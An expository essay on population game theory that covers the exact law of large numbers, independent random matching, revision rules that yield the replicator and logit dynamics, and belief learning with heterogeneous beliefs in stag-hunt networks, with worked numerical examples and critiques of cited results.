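Qiao, Sun and Zhang (2014), in *Conditional Exact Law of Large Numbers and Asymmetric Information Economies with Aggregate Uncertainty*, recall that the converse also holds in a Fubini extension. If every fixed group of positive share has a non-random distribution of outcomes, then the outcomes are essentially independent. They also extend the law to agents whose choices are independent only conditional on a common shock, such as the day's news.

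### Independent matching exists

Duffie and Sun (2007), in *Existence of Independent Random Matching*, proved that an independent random matching exists for some continuum of agents and Fubini extension. In this matching, each agent has one mutual partner, population shares are preserved, each agent's chance of meeting a given type equals that type's share, and partners' types are independent across agents. The same matching works for every assignment of finitely many types. By the exact law, if types k and l have shares pₖ and pₗ, then a share pₖpₗ of the population consists of type-k agents who meet type-l agents. If 30% of agents hunt stag and the rest hunt hare, 9% of the population are stag hunters who meet stag hunters, 21% are stag hunters who meet hare hunters, 21% are hare hunters who meet stag hunters, and 49% are hare hunters who meet hare hunters.

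The proof uses nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics that adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Take N agents, where N is an infinitely large even number, and make every way of dividing them into pairs equally likely.
2. A given agent then meets any particular other agent with probability 1/(N − 1).
3. Two given agents meet two particular other agents, one each, with probability 1/((N − 1)(N − 3)). Full independence would make this 1/(N − 1)².
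4. When one adds these probabilities over whole groups of agents, the discrepancy is infinitely small. Rounding it away gives exact independence.

This set has as many agents as the unit interval has points, so the agents can still be labeled with numbers between 0 and 1, but a group's share of the population no longer corresponds to ordinary length. Podczeck and Puzzello later proved an existence theorem without nonstandard analysis. Their theorem allows infinitely many types, so a type can record an agent's exact belief. In their matching, the agents' partners are independent, not only the partners' types.

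Learning requires repeated rounds, and Duffie and Sun also proved that independent random matching exists in this setting. In each round of their model, agents first change type at random, then meet partners or remain unmatched, and then may change type again because of the meeting. Suppose that half of the stag hunters who meet a hare hunter switch to hare, and nobody else switches. A share p of stag hunters then becomes p − ½p(1 − p) in the next round. Starting from 0.3, the share is 0.195 after one round and about 0.117 after two, with probability one. Each agent's type follows a Markov chain, so its next type depends only on its current one, and these chains are independent across almost all pairs of agents.

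Belief learning fits this scheme if an agent's type records its initial belief and what it has seen. The first random change represents the choice of a strategy by logit response, and the change after the meeting adds the partner's strategy to the record. Duffie and Sun assume finitely many types, which is enough for any fixed number of rounds if there are finitely many initial beliefs. They leave random type changes in an infinite type space for later work.

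Later models also let the chance of a meeting depend on the agents' types. *Liquidity based modeling of asset price bubbles via random matching* (2022) extends such directed matching and notes that the original existence proof relies heavily on nonstandard analysis.

### How pairing creates dependence in a finite population

In a finite population, we can calculate the discrepancies in this proof. Suppose ten agents, three of whom hunt stag, are paired at random. Agents cannot meet themselves, so a stag hunter has nine possible partners, two of whom hunt stag. Its chance of meeting another stag hunter is therefore 2/9, or about 22%, instead of 30%, and its expected payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.89. A hare hunter has a 3/9 chance of meeting a stag hunter, which raises its expected payoff slightly, from 1.3 to 1.33.

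Mutual partnership creates a separate dependence between agents. Suppose the three stag hunters are Ann, Bob and Cara. Ann and Bob can both meet a stag hunter only by meeting each other, since if Ann meets Cara, Bob must meet a hare hunter. The chance of this is 1/9, or about 11%. If their meetings were independent, it would be (2/9)², or about 5%. The table shows how the discrepancy shrinks when 30% of the population hunts stag.

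| Agents | Chance that a stag hunter meets another | Chance that two given stag hunters both do | The same if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.222 | 0.1111 | 0.0494 |
| 100 | 0.293 | 0.0888 | 0.0858 |
| 1,000 | 0.299 | 0.0899 | 0.0896 |
| Continuum | 0.300 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |

In a large population, the gap between the last two columns is about 0.28/N. This is small for any two agents, but it adds up over the many pairs in the population. However large the finite population, the variance of the fraction of stag hunters who meet another stag hunter is about 40% higher than it would be if their meetings were independent.

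Population network games pair members of different populations, which changes the calculation. Suppose two populations of ten agents each contain three stag hunters, and every agent meets one member of the other population. An agent meets a stag hunter with probability exactly 0.3, because the agent isn't in the population its partner comes from. Partners are still unique, so if one agent meets a stag hunter, only two are left for the other nine agents in its population. Two agents in the same population therefore both meet stag hunters with probability 0.3 × 2/9, or about 0.067. This is less than the 0.09 under independence, whereas pairing within a population made the joint event more likely in the earlier example. The proof that uses an infinitely large N also works for two populations, since this discrepancy vanishes too.

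### The continuum as shorthand for a limit

Some economists see no need for a literal continuum of independent agents. They treat a statement about the continuum as shorthand for what happens in a sequence of ever larger finite populations. Feldman and Gilles observed that a formal appeal to the law of large numbers requires such a sequence in any case.

Uhlig (1996), in *A law of large numbers for large economies*, applies a version of this idea by cutting the unit interval into n small pieces, choosing one agent from each, and averaging their outcomes. If the outcomes are uncorrelated and have the same mean and variance, the variance of this average is the individual variance divided by n, so it tends to zero as n grows. Uhlig defines the average over the continuum as the limit of these averages, which avoids asking whether each realised pattern is measurable. Hammond proposes a similar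 definition, based on averages over ever larger random samples of agents. Both definitions give the expected share in a single round, but neither assigns partners to agents or follows them through repeated meetings.

For repeated matching, Boylan also showed that the deterministic model is a good approximation over finitely many periods if the population is large enough. In *Continuous Approximation of Dynamical-Systems with Randomly Matched Individuals*, Boylan (1995) derived a differential equation in the limit where matches become very frequent and each involves a very small proportion of the population. Duffie and Sun reply that carrying finite-population approximations through every step of a complicated model is intractable at best. With a continuum, they can calculate the population's path directly from one agent's transition probabilities.

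This is a good reason to use the continuum, but a separate approximation result is still needed. *A Mean Field Game of Optimal Stopping* (Nutz, 2016) uses the exact law to eliminate individual noise from a continuum model and treats the passage from n players to the limit as a separate question. The existence theorem guarantees that the assumptions of random matching are consistent with each other, and the exact law then makes the population's path deterministic. Neither result involves a finite population, so neither can give the approximation error for a given population size.

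Finite populations with the same continuum description can also deviate from it by different amounts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 agents hunt stag, and consider the fraction of these 300 who meet another stag hunter. This fraction has a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points if agents pair off within the population, and about 2.2 points if they pair off with a second population of the same size and composition. If each agent instead draws a partner from that second population independently, so that several agents can draw the same one, the standard deviation is about 2.6 points. In the continuum, the fraction is exactly 30% in all three cases.

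## How does one agent's rule for changing strategy become an equation for the population?

Random matching determines what each strategy earns in a given population state. The state then changes as agents respond to those earnings. A revision rule specifies this response as the probability, in each state, that an agent switches from one strategy to another. If behaviour changes only a little at a time, counting the agents who switch gives a differential equation for the population shares.

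### Inflow minus outflow

Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, gives every agent an alarm clock that rings at random times, independently of all the other clocks. Suppose each clock rings once per unit of time on average. An agent keeps its strategy until its clock rings and then reviews it. Let pᵣₛ be the probability that a reviewing agent who plays r switches to s. In a population of N agents, over a short time dt:

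1. About N dt clocks ring.
2. Every agent is equally likely to be reviewing, so about xᵣN dt of the reviewers play r.
3. Of these, about xᵣpᵣₛN dt switch to s. The sum over all other strategies r is the inflow to s.
4. About xₛN dt of the reviewers already play s. Those who switch to something else are the outflow.

Dividing by N turns numbers of agents into shares, which gives the mean dynamic:

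dxₛ/dt = Σᵣ xᵣpᵣₛ − xₛ Σᵣ pₛᵣ.

Both sums run over the strategies r other than s. In a game with several populations, each population has its own equation, which depends on the neighbours' shares through the payoffs.

The equation has exactly one solution from each starting state if a small change in the state causes at most a proportional change in the right-hand side. Exact best replies violate this condition. If both populations in the stag hunt start with exactly a third of their members playing S, the equation has solutions in which they stay there forever, leave immediately for one of the pure equilibria, or leave after any delay.

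The derivation uses expected numbers, and Szabó and Fáth show that this is an approximation in finite populations. The exact equation for the average share averages the switching rate over all the states the population might be in, while the mean dynamic uses the switching rate in the average state. Suppose a population is equally likely to have 20% or 40% stag hunters. With β = 10, the logit response averages 0.45 over the two cases, but it is only 0.27 at the average share of 30%. A continuum with independent choices has no such random spread.

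### Imitation gives the replicator equation

Suppose a reviewing agent looks at one random member of its own population and copies that agent only if it earns more, with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. Sandholm credits this rule, called pairwise proportional imitation, to Helbing and Schlag. The constant of proportionality affects only the speed, so we can choose the unit of time that makes it 1. An agent who plays r then switches to s at the rate xₛ[uₛ − uᵣ]₊, where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The mean dynamic becomes

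dxₛ/dt = Σᵣ xᵣxₛ[uₛ − uᵣ]₊ − xₛ Σᵣ xᵣ[uᵣ − uₛ]₊.

For each r, at most one of the two brackets is nonzero, and the first minus the second is always uₛ − uᵣ. Hence

dxₛ/dt = xₛ Σᵣ xᵣ(uₛ − uᵣ) = xₛ(uₛ − ū),

where ū is the average payoff in the population. This is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 as a model of biological reproduction. A strategy's share grows in percentage terms at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average, and a strategy that nobody plays never appears.

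In the stag hunt with 30% playing S in both populations, S earns 1.2 and the average payoff is 1.27. The share of stag hunters therefore falls at a rate of 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021.

Agents who follow different rules can produce the same equation. Suppose an agent looks only at its own payoff uᵣ and copies a random member of its population at the rate K − uᵣ, where K is at least as large as any payoff. If agents who copy their own strategy are counted in both flows, the inflow to s is xₛ(K − ū) and the outflow is xₛ(K − uₛ), so xₛ again changes at the rate xₛ(uₛ − ū).

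With K = 4 in the stag hunt, agents switch from S to H at a rate of 0.588 and from H to S at 0.567. Under pairwise imitation, they switch from S to H at 0.021 and never from H to S. The population follows the same path under both rules, although agents switch 55 times as often under the first. Data on population shares alone could not distinguish the two rules, however well the replicator equation fitted the data.

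### Logit revision gives a different equation

An agent who revises by logit response ignores its current strategy and chooses s with the logit probability Lₛ. Every pᵣₛ is therefore equal to Lₛ. Some reviewers choose the strategy they already play, but they add the same amount to the inflow and the outflow, so we can include them in both sums:

dxₛ/dt = Σᵣ xᵣLₛ − xₛ Σᵣ Lᵣ = Lₛ − xₛ.

The last step holds because the shares add up to one, as do the logit probabilities. Each share moves towards its logit probability at a speed equal to the distance between the two. The populations are therefore at rest only in a quantal response equilibrium.

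With 30% playing S in both populations and β = 10, H earns 0.1 more than S, and the logit response is 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269. Agents switch from H to S at a rate of 0.188 and from S to H at 0.219, so the share playing S falls at about 0.031 per unit of time. The fall speeds up at first as H's payoff advantage grows, and the share reaches 15% after about 1.1 units of time. By then, a third of the agents have not yet reviewed their strategy, including about two thirds of those still playing S.

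The two equations can also move a population in opposite directions. If 32% of each population plays S, H earns slightly more, so imitation reduces the share of stag hunters. But logit agents with β = 10 make enough mistakes to choose S with probability 0.40, so their share of stag hunters rises until nearly everyone hunts stag. The turning point is about 30.6% for these logit agents and a third under imitation.

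Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Mean Dynamics*, compare a wider range of rules in a coordination game with strategies A and B. As with S in the stag hunt, B has a payoff advantage of 3x − 1 when a share x of the population plays it. If 30% play B at the start, pairwise proportional imitation leads everyone to play A. If agents reviewing their strategy instead choose each strategy with a probability proportional to its expected payoff, everyone ends up playing B. Both rules favour strategies with higher payoffs, so a result proved only for the replicator equation may not hold for other payoff-driven learning rules.

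### Why a continuum is not enough

The mean dynamic assumes that few agents review their strategies in any short period, which a continuum of agents does not guarantee. If every agent makes a logit revision at the end of each round, the law of large numbers removes the randomness, but the population still moves in jumps. The share of stag hunters falls from 30% to 26.9%, then 12.7%, then 0.2%. This path follows a difference equation, which gives the next round's state in terms of the current one.

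More generally, suppose a fraction δ of each population revises in every round. The share playing S then changes from x to x + δ(L − x), where L is the logit response. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that this is a step of size δ in Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. A differential equation therefore approximates the process well when N is large and δ is small.

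Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, meet both conditions by taking a single limit. In their model, N is the population size, and one randomly chosen agent reviews its strategy in each period of length 1/N. If it switches, a population share changes by 1/N. As N grows, the noise and the step size both go to zero.

Timing can change the outcome even in the stag hunt. Suppose everyone in one population starts with H, everyone in the other starts with S, and β = 10. If all agents revise together, nearly everyone in both populations switches, then switches back in the next round, and the populations keep swapping strategies forever. Each stag hunter almost always meets a hare hunter and earns nothing.

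With staggered reviews, the share of stag hunters in each population changes gradually. After about 0.4 units of time, a third of the first population hunts stag, while two thirds of the second still do. From then on, stag is the better reply in both populations, and nearly everyone ends up hunting it. Partial staggering can be enough to produce this outcome. The populations keep swapping strategies if 80% of agents revise in each round, but they settle on stag if half do.

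According to Szabó and Fáth, simultaneous updating suits species with separate generations or seasonal breeding, while staggered updating is more typical of economic applications. But simultaneous updating can also produce small changes. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) compares the Wright–Fisher process, which replaces a whole generation at once, with the Moran process, which replaces one individual at a time. The two processes become very similar when payoffs only weakly affect reproduction.

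### Cycles and chaos in discrete time

In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) study three models that approach the replicator equation as the time step δ goes to zero. A single continuum population plays a game in which agents prefer the less crowded strategy. An agent who plays A earns γ_A from a partner who plays B, an agent who plays B earns γ_B from a partner who plays A, and two agents with the same strategy earn nothing. If we scale the payoffs so that γ_A + γ_B = 1, a share p = γ_A of the population plays A at the mixed equilibrium. Solutions of the replicator equation converge to p from every state in which both strategies are present.

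| Model | Next share of strategy s | Behaviour at large δ |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | xₛ(1 + δuₛ) / (1 + δū) | Converges to p for every δ |
| Pairwise proportional imitation | xₛ + δxₛ(uₛ − ū) | Converges, cycles or becomes chaotic, depending on p |
| Exponential weights | xₛ exp(δuₛ) / Σᵣ xᵣ exp(δuᵣ) | Alternates between two states if p = 1/2, otherwise becomes chaotic |

Exponential weights is a learning algorithm that favours strategies with high total past payoffs.

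The models differ in how strongly they correct a small deviation from p. In the reproduction model, each step multiplies the deviation by 1/(1 + δp(1 − p)), which is always between 0 and 1, so the population approaches p without overshooting. In the other two models, the factor is 1 − δp(1 − p). When δ exceeds 2/(p(1 − p)), this factor is below −1, so each step moves the population past p to a larger deviation on the other side. This threshold is 8 for p = 1/2 and higher for any other p.

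Under exponential weights with p = 1/2, δ = 10 and 60% of agents playing A at the start, the share playing A moves to 36%, 70%, 24% and 81%, then eventually alternates between about 14% and 86%. If p is not exactly 1/2, a large enough δ leads to chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke. There is then an uncountable set of starting states for which the paths from any two come arbitrarily close together and separate again infinitely often.

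Imitation is unstable over a narrower range of p than exponential weights. It converges for every permitted δ if p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, and the proof of chaos covers p between about 0.444 and 0.556. When p = 0.45, both imitation and exponential weights lose stability at δ ≈ 8.1. Cycles of length three, which imply chaos in these models, appear at about δ = 12.5 under imitation but not until about 55.5 under exponential weights.

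These values of δ are hard to reconcile with one agent copying another. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos limit δ so that population shares stay between 0 and 1. But an agent who has observed a better-paid agent copies it with probability δ times the payoff gap, which can exceed 1 at a much smaller δ. For p = 1/2, the probability is valid in every state only if δ ≤ 2, and the model then always converges. If we cap the probability at 1, the equilibrium still becomes unstable above δ = 8, because payoff gaps near it are too small for the cap to have any effect. However, the proof of chaos doesn't cover the capped rule. Exponential weights avoids this problem because its formula gives valid shares for any δ.

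### One learner taking many small steps

The replicator equation can also describe individual learners, without any large population. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, derived it from a version of Bush and Mosteller's psychological learning model. In this rule, often called Cross learning, each player has a mixed strategy and receives payoffs between 0 and 1. After playing s and receiving a payoff v, the player increases the probability xₛ of s by αv(1 − xₛ) and reduces the probability xᵣ of every other strategy r by αvxᵣ, where the learning rate α sets the step size.

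The player chooses s with probability xₛ, and each other strategy r with probability xᵣ. The expected change in the probability of s is therefore

xₛ · αuₛ(1 − xₛ) − Σᵣ xᵣ · αuᵣxₛ = αxₛ(uₛ − ū),

where the sum runs over the other strategies. This is α times the right-hand side of the replicator equation. Börgers and Sarin showed that the learning process converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, in which the steps become smaller and more frequent.

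A single step can differ greatly from what the equation predicts. Dividing the stag-hunt payoffs by four puts them between 0 and 1. If a player and its partner each play S with probability 0.3 and α = 0.1, the player's probability of S rises to 0.37 when both play S and stays at 0.3 when only the player does. It falls to 0.285 when only the partner plays S and to 0.2925 when neither does. The expected change is −0.0005, but the standard deviation is about 0.023.

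Averaging over rounds reduces this noise slowly. Suppose the partner keeps playing S 30% of the time. With α = 0.001, one unit of time in the replicator equation takes 1,000 rounds. The equation predicts that the player's probability will fall by about half a percentage point over those rounds, but chance typically moves it by about 0.7 points. Reducing α to 0.00001 cuts the chance movement to about 0.07 points, but the same predicted fall takes 100,000 rounds.

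A learner can also reduce noise by playing a batch of games before each update, as in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011). Very long batches remove the noise but still leave a difference equation unless each update is small. For small updates, the learners follow the replicator equation with an extra term that represents forgetting:

dxₛ/dt = b xₛ(uₛ − ū) − a xₛ(log xₛ − Σᵣ xᵣ log xᵣ).

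Here b measures how strongly learners respond to payoffs, a measures how fast they forget, and the sum runs over all strategies. If every strategy is in use and the shares are constant, then uₛ − (a/b) log xₛ is the same for all strategies, as in a quantal response equilibrium with β = b/a. Forgetful learners and logit revisers therefore have the same equilibria, although they follow different paths.

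### Averaging over agents and averaging over rounds

Benaïm and Weibull compare their model with Börgers and Sarin's. In both, the steps become smaller at the same rate as they become more frequent. But in Benaïm and Weibull's model, different agents switch strategies, and each switch changes a population share by 1/N, while in Börgers and Sarin's model a player repeatedly adjusts its own mixed strategy by varying amounts.

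The same equation therefore supports different conclusions about individuals, depending on how it is derived. When it comes from averaging over many agents, it predicts the share playing each strategy. As the share hunting stag falls smoothly from 30% to 15%, each agent plays either H or S and occasionally switches. Calculating the chance of a switch requires the revision rule as well as the population path. When the equation comes from averaging over many small steps, it approximates one learner's mixed strategy. This approximation needs only two players, but they must learn slowly.

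When individual steps are large, the replicator equation may not describe average behaviour exactly, even in an infinitely large population. Suppose a continuum of Cross learners all start by playing S with probability 0.3, and α = 0.1. After one round they have four different probabilities, from 0.285 to 0.37, and the equation is no longer exact for their average. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, instead follow the whole distribution of mixed strategies, with the ordinary replicator equation as a special case. The distribution matters because, as Hu, Leung and colleagues point out, a Cross learner whose probability reaches 0 or 1 never changes again. If everyone in both populations plays S with probability 0.3, the average starts to fall, but if 30% always play S and the rest never do, it stays at 0.3.

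## What if agents in one population hold different beliefs?

The mean dynamic tracks only the share of agents playing each strategy, which is enough when agents respond to current payoffs. But agents who learn from experience also carry beliefs from one round to the next, so two populations with the same strategy shares can react differently later. Suppose that in one population, half the agents hunt stag because they are nearly sure their partners will, and half hunt hare because they are nearly sure their partners won't. In another, everyone is indifferent and hunts stag half the time. Both populations have 50% stag hunters on average, but a little evidence changes behaviour much more in the second.

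Because the logit response is not linear in the belief, a population's average play can differ from the logit response to its average belief. The state of a learning population is therefore the whole distribution of its members' beliefs.

### Smooth fictitious play

Smooth fictitious play is the standard model of belief learning. Each agent acts as if its partners draw their strategies from a fixed but unknown distribution, which it estimates from past observations. In a population network game, Hu and colleagues define the rule as follows:

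1. An agent keeps a weight for every strategy of every neighbouring population. At the start, the weights for each neighbour add up to λ, which acts as the number of observations the agent already has.
2. The agent's belief in a strategy is that strategy's weight divided by the total for that neighbour.
3. The agent adds up its expected payoffs over all neighbours and plays the logit response.
4. The agent observes the average mixed strategy x̄ in each neighbouring population and adds it to the weights, so each total grows by one.

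If μ(t) is the belief after t rounds, then

μ(t + 1) = μ(t) + (x̄(t) − μ(t)) / (λ + t + 1).

The belief moves part of the way towards what the agent has just observed, and the steps get smaller as observations accumulate. With λ = 10, an agent who expects stag 30% of the time and then observes it 50% of the time raises its expectation to about 31.8%.

Step 4 is an odd fit with random matching, because agents play against individual partners but learn from the average of the whole neighbouring population. Hu, Soh and Piliouras defend this assumption in *The Best of Both Worlds in Network Population Games*, the published version of the 2023 preprint, by pointing to public statistics such as the average household income of each US state.

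### An equation for the density of beliefs

In the stag hunt, a single number μ describes an agent's belief, namely the probability that a partner plays S. Let p(μ, t) be the density of agents with belief μ at time t. To get a continuous-time equation, Hu and colleagues divide each update into many small steps and let the step size go to zero. An agent with belief μ then moves along the line from 0 to 1 at the speed

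v = (x̄ − μ) / (λ + t + 1).

Agents with the same belief move together. Over a short time dt, the number passing any point μ is pv dt. The number of agents in a small interval therefore changes by what flows in at one end minus what flows out at the other, which gives

∂p/∂t = −∂(pv)/∂μ.

This is a continuity equation, which physicists also use for a fluid that flows without being created or destroyed. With more than two strategies, μ is a list of probabilities, and the right-hand side sums one such term for each direction in which beliefs can move. The equations for different populations are coupled because x̄ depends on what agents in the observed population believe about their own neighbours.

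Hu and colleagues assume that the initial density is smooth and that no agent starts out completely certain. They also use a single density for beliefs about a given population, whoever holds them. If a population has two neighbours with different opinions of it, the model needs a separate density for each neighbour.

### Why disagreement fades

Consider two agents in the same population with different initial beliefs. Both see the same x̄, so it cancels when we subtract one update from the other. Their disagreement D satisfies

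D(t + 1) = D(t) × (λ + t) / (λ + t + 1),

so D(t) = D(0) × λ/(λ + t). It halves in the first λ rounds, whatever game the agents play. The variance of beliefs is proportional to the square of such differences, so it falls to a quarter over the same time.

The continuity equation gives almost the same law. Multiplying it by μ and integrating gives the speed of the mean belief μ̄, which is (x̄ − μ̄)/(λ + t + 1). Doing the same with μ² gives 2(x̄μ̄ − E[μ²])/(λ + t + 1) for the rate of change of E[μ²], the average squared belief. The variance is E[μ²] − μ̄², so

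dVar/dt = [2(x̄μ̄ − E[μ²]) − 2μ̄(x̄ − μ̄)] / (λ + t + 1) = −2Var / (λ + t + 1).

Again x̄ drops out. The solution is

Var(t) = ((λ + 1)/(λ + t + 1))² Var(0).

For λ = 10, this gives a variance after ten rounds of 27% of its initial value, while the original round-by-round rule gives exactly 25%. The difference comes from replacing discrete rounds with continuous time.

Hu and colleagues call the result somewhat counterintuitive, since one might expect beliefs to settle into a lasting distribution. It seems less surprising given that every agent averages the same observations into its belief. The law holds just as exactly for ten agents as for a continuum, provided all ten observe the same average. The agents also don't need to share the same λ. With a larger λ, an agent's initial belief fades more slowly, but its belief still approaches the same running average of past play.

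The cancellation also means that every agent's distance from the mean belief shrinks by the same factor, so the density keeps its shape and narrows around a moving centre. Only the path of the mean is then unknown, and we can calculate it by averaging the logit response over the initial beliefs, suitably shifted and narrowed. Hu and colleagues treat the continuity equation as too hard to solve in general and turn to approximations, which this learning rule does not require.

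Sharing observations matters more than playing the same game in bringing a population's beliefs into agreement. In the preprint's example, there are two populations in which A always plays with B, and C always plays with D. If the game is the stag hunt, and A and B start out expecting stag while C and D expect hare, each pair's play confirms its expectations, and the disagreement within each population lasts.

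Random rematching can restore agreement even when agents see only their own matches. Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011) studied this harder case for two populations in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*, and found conditions under which beliefs become homogeneous and long-run behaviour is the same as with one representative agent in each role. Their approach gives much less detail than the density equation about how initial beliefs affect the path.

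### The same mean belief can lead to opposite outcomes

Disagreement among agents can determine which equilibrium a population reaches, even if the disagreement eventually disappears. One example is the two-population stag hunt with β = 10 and λ = 10, where S is the better reply if a partner plays it more than a third of the time. In the first case, everyone in both populations believes that partners play S with probability 0.3. In the second, half of each population believes the probability is 0.05 and the other half believes it is 0.55, so the mean belief is also 0.3.

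If all agents hold belief 0.3, each plays S (stag) with probability 0.27. This is less than they expected, so their beliefs fall and S becomes even less attractive. In the divided populations, the pessimists almost never play S and the optimists almost always do, so about half of all agents play S from the start, far more than the average agent expected.

| Rounds completed | Uniform: mean belief in S | Uniform: share playing S | Divided: mean belief in S | Divided: share playing S |
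|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 27% | 0.30 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 15% | 0.37 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 5% | 0.41 | 59% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 1% | 0.54 | 99% |

After 14 rounds, even the former pessimists expect stag often enough to prefer it. The optimists never had to change their minds.

Hu and colleagues found the same effect with less extreme disagreement. They drew initial beliefs from two bell-shaped distributions with a mean of 0.3 and variances of about 0.0005 and 0.01. In the first case, about 29% of agents initially hunt stag and the populations end up hunting hare. In the second, about 37% do and the populations end up hunting stag. Simulations with 1,000 agents per population, averaged over 100 runs, agreed with the continuity equation. But they are a limited test of the continuum, because if agents observe average mixed strategies, as the rule specifies, only the initial beliefs are random.

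The starting mean of 0.3 is also just below the turning point of about 0.306 for a uniform population, so a little disagreement is enough to change the outcome.

Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement helps a population reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium (S, S) instead of (H, H), which they call the risk-dominant equilibrium. That label is mistaken, because under their payoffs (S, S) is both payoff dominant and risk dominant. The published version keeps both the payoffs and the mistake from the preprint.

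When half the agents firmly believe that S is better and the other half firmly believe that H is, play splits evenly and everyone's belief moves towards one half. The risk-dominant strategy is by definition the best reply to an even split, so this kind of strong disagreement favours it. Disagreement favours the better equilibrium here only because that equilibrium is also risk-dominant.

In the stag hunt that Hu, Hu and colleagues use in their 2025 paper, a stag hunter earns 10 with another stag hunter and 1 with a hare hunter, while a hare hunter earns 8 with a stag hunter and 5 with another hare hunter. Two stag hunters do best, but hunting stag is the better reply only if partners do so more than two thirds of the time. With β = 10 and λ = 10, a population ends up hunting stag if everyone starts out believing that a partner will hunt stag with probability 0.7. If half believe 0.45 and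 half 0.95, the mean is still 0.7, but only the more optimistic half hunts stag at first. After 15 rounds, the optimists have seen enough hare hunting to prefer hare too, and everyone ends up at the worse equilibrium.

### Moment closure

To study the effect of disagreement for many starting points, Hu and colleagues replace the density with its mean and variance. They expand the logit response L around the mean belief and keep terms up to the second order. In the stag hunt, this gives

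x̄ ≈ L(μ̄) + ½ L″(μ̄) Var,

where L″ is the second derivative of L, a measure of its curvature. Below the threshold of one third, L curves upwards and disagreement adds stag hunters. Above the threshold it curves downwards and disagreement removes them.

Dropping the third and higher moments in this way is called moment closure. Because the variance law already gives Var(t), this turns the equation for a density into an ordinary differential equation for the mean. The printed formula for the general case also omits the covariances between beliefs about different strategies of the same neighbour, which cannot all be zero because the beliefs add up to one. The one-variable version above avoids this problem.

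Hu and colleagues argue that the missing terms are small because beliefs lie between 0 and 1. But the nth term also contains the nth power of 3β, so the approximation is reliable only when 3β times the standard deviation of beliefs is small. In the simulation with the narrow distribution, this product is about 0.7, and the formula correctly predicts 29% stag hunters. With the wide distribution, the product is 3, and the formula predicts 68% when the exact answer is 37%. For the divided populations in the table, it predicts 280%.

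The variance always becomes small enough eventually, but by then the population may already be committed to one equilibrium. The preprint reports that changing the third and higher moments did not change the outcome in its experiments. It can, as these three pairs of populations with β = 10, λ = 10 and a mean belief of 0.32 show:

| Initial beliefs in S | Standard deviation | Initial share playing S | Final outcome |
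|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 0.32 | 0 | 40% | Stag |
| Half 0.11, half 0.53 | 0.21 | 50% | Stag |
| 90% at 0.25, 10% at 0.95 | 0.21 | 17% | Hare |

The last two belief distributions have the same mean and variance. In the last one, a few extreme optimists raise the mean belief without adding many stag hunters, and disagreement leads to the equilibrium that a population with uniform beliefs would have avoided. Replacing each group's belief with a narrow, smooth spread around it satisfies the smoothness assumption without changing the outcomes.

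This limits what we can learn from Hu and colleagues' maps, which show that for β = 5 the region leading to (S, S) expands as the variance rises from 0 to 0.1. At a variance of 0.1, 3β times the standard deviation is about 4.7. The maps' boundaries are only rough because they come from the closed equation for the mean. The simulations with bell-shaped beliefs are more reliable because Hu and colleagues solved the full continuity equation numerically.

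### Independence between beliefs

Hu and colleagues also assume that an agent's beliefs about one neighbour are statistically independent of its beliefs about another. Their reason is that agents keep and update these beliefs separately. But separate updating preserves any correlation present at the start, and an agent who is optimistic about one group may well be optimistic about others.

Suppose a population plays the original stag hunt with two neighbours. Half of its members believe that the first neighbour plays S with probability 0.1, and half believe 0.7. Opinions of the second neighbour are divided in the same way. With β = 10, the share hunting stag depends on who holds which pair of beliefs:

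- If the same people are optimistic about both neighbours, 50% hunt stag.
- If the two beliefs are independent, 74% do.
- If everyone is optimistic about exactly one neighbour, 98% do.

With only two populations, each agent has one neighbour and the assumption has no effect. The variance law doesn't need it in any network.

### When play converges to a quantal response equilibrium

Even when all agents in each population share the same belief, play may not settle down, because the populations can keep changing their strategies in response to each other. Hu and colleagues therefore study this simpler case first. Each population's belief equation then has the same form as a single agent's, and its resting points are exactly the quantal response equilibria.

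Their first theorem covers competitive networks, also called weighted zero-sum networks. These are games in which one can multiply each population's payoff by a fixed positive number so that the total is always zero. Beliefs then converge to the unique quantal response equilibrium from every starting point. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the system comes to rest:

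1. Add to each population's payoff a bonus of −(1/β) Σₛ xₛ log xₛ, which rewards mixing. The logit response is the strategy that maximises the total.
2. For each population, compare this maximum with the total it would get by playing as others believe it plays. The gap is never negative, and all the gaps are zero only at a quantal response equilibrium.
3. Take the weighted sum of the gaps and differentiate it with respect to time. The payoff terms cancel because the game is zero-sum.
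4. The bonus terms that remain are negative away from equilibrium, because the bonus is strictly concave. The sum of the gaps therefore keeps falling.

The second theorem covers coordination games in which two partners always receive the same payoff. The network must be a star, with one hub joined to every other population, or several separate stars. Play then converges to the set of quantal response equilibria, but the theorem does not determine which one. The stag hunt's printed payoffs don't meet the payoff condition, because a hare hunter who meets a stag hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets 0. Subtracting 2 from an agent's payoffs whenever its partner plays S makes the partners' payoffs equal without changing any logit response.

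Convergence is slow in ordinary time because each observation counts for less than the one before. The equations run at a steady pace only in logarithmic time, τ = ln((λ + t + 1)/(λ + 1)), so each unit of τ takes about 2.7 times as many rounds as the last.

Hu and colleagues extend both theorems to populations whose agents hold different beliefs. They first show that the equation for the mean belief approaches the equation for identical agents as the variance of beliefs goes to zero. They then apply a theorem that Horst Thieme proved in 1992 about equations whose time dependence fades. Their published argument uses moment closure and independence in the first step, but it needs neither. The slope of the logit response is bounded, so average play differs from the response to the mean belief by at most a constant times the spread of beliefs, which goes to zero. The convergence results are therefore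 more reliable than the maps showing which equilibrium a population reaches.

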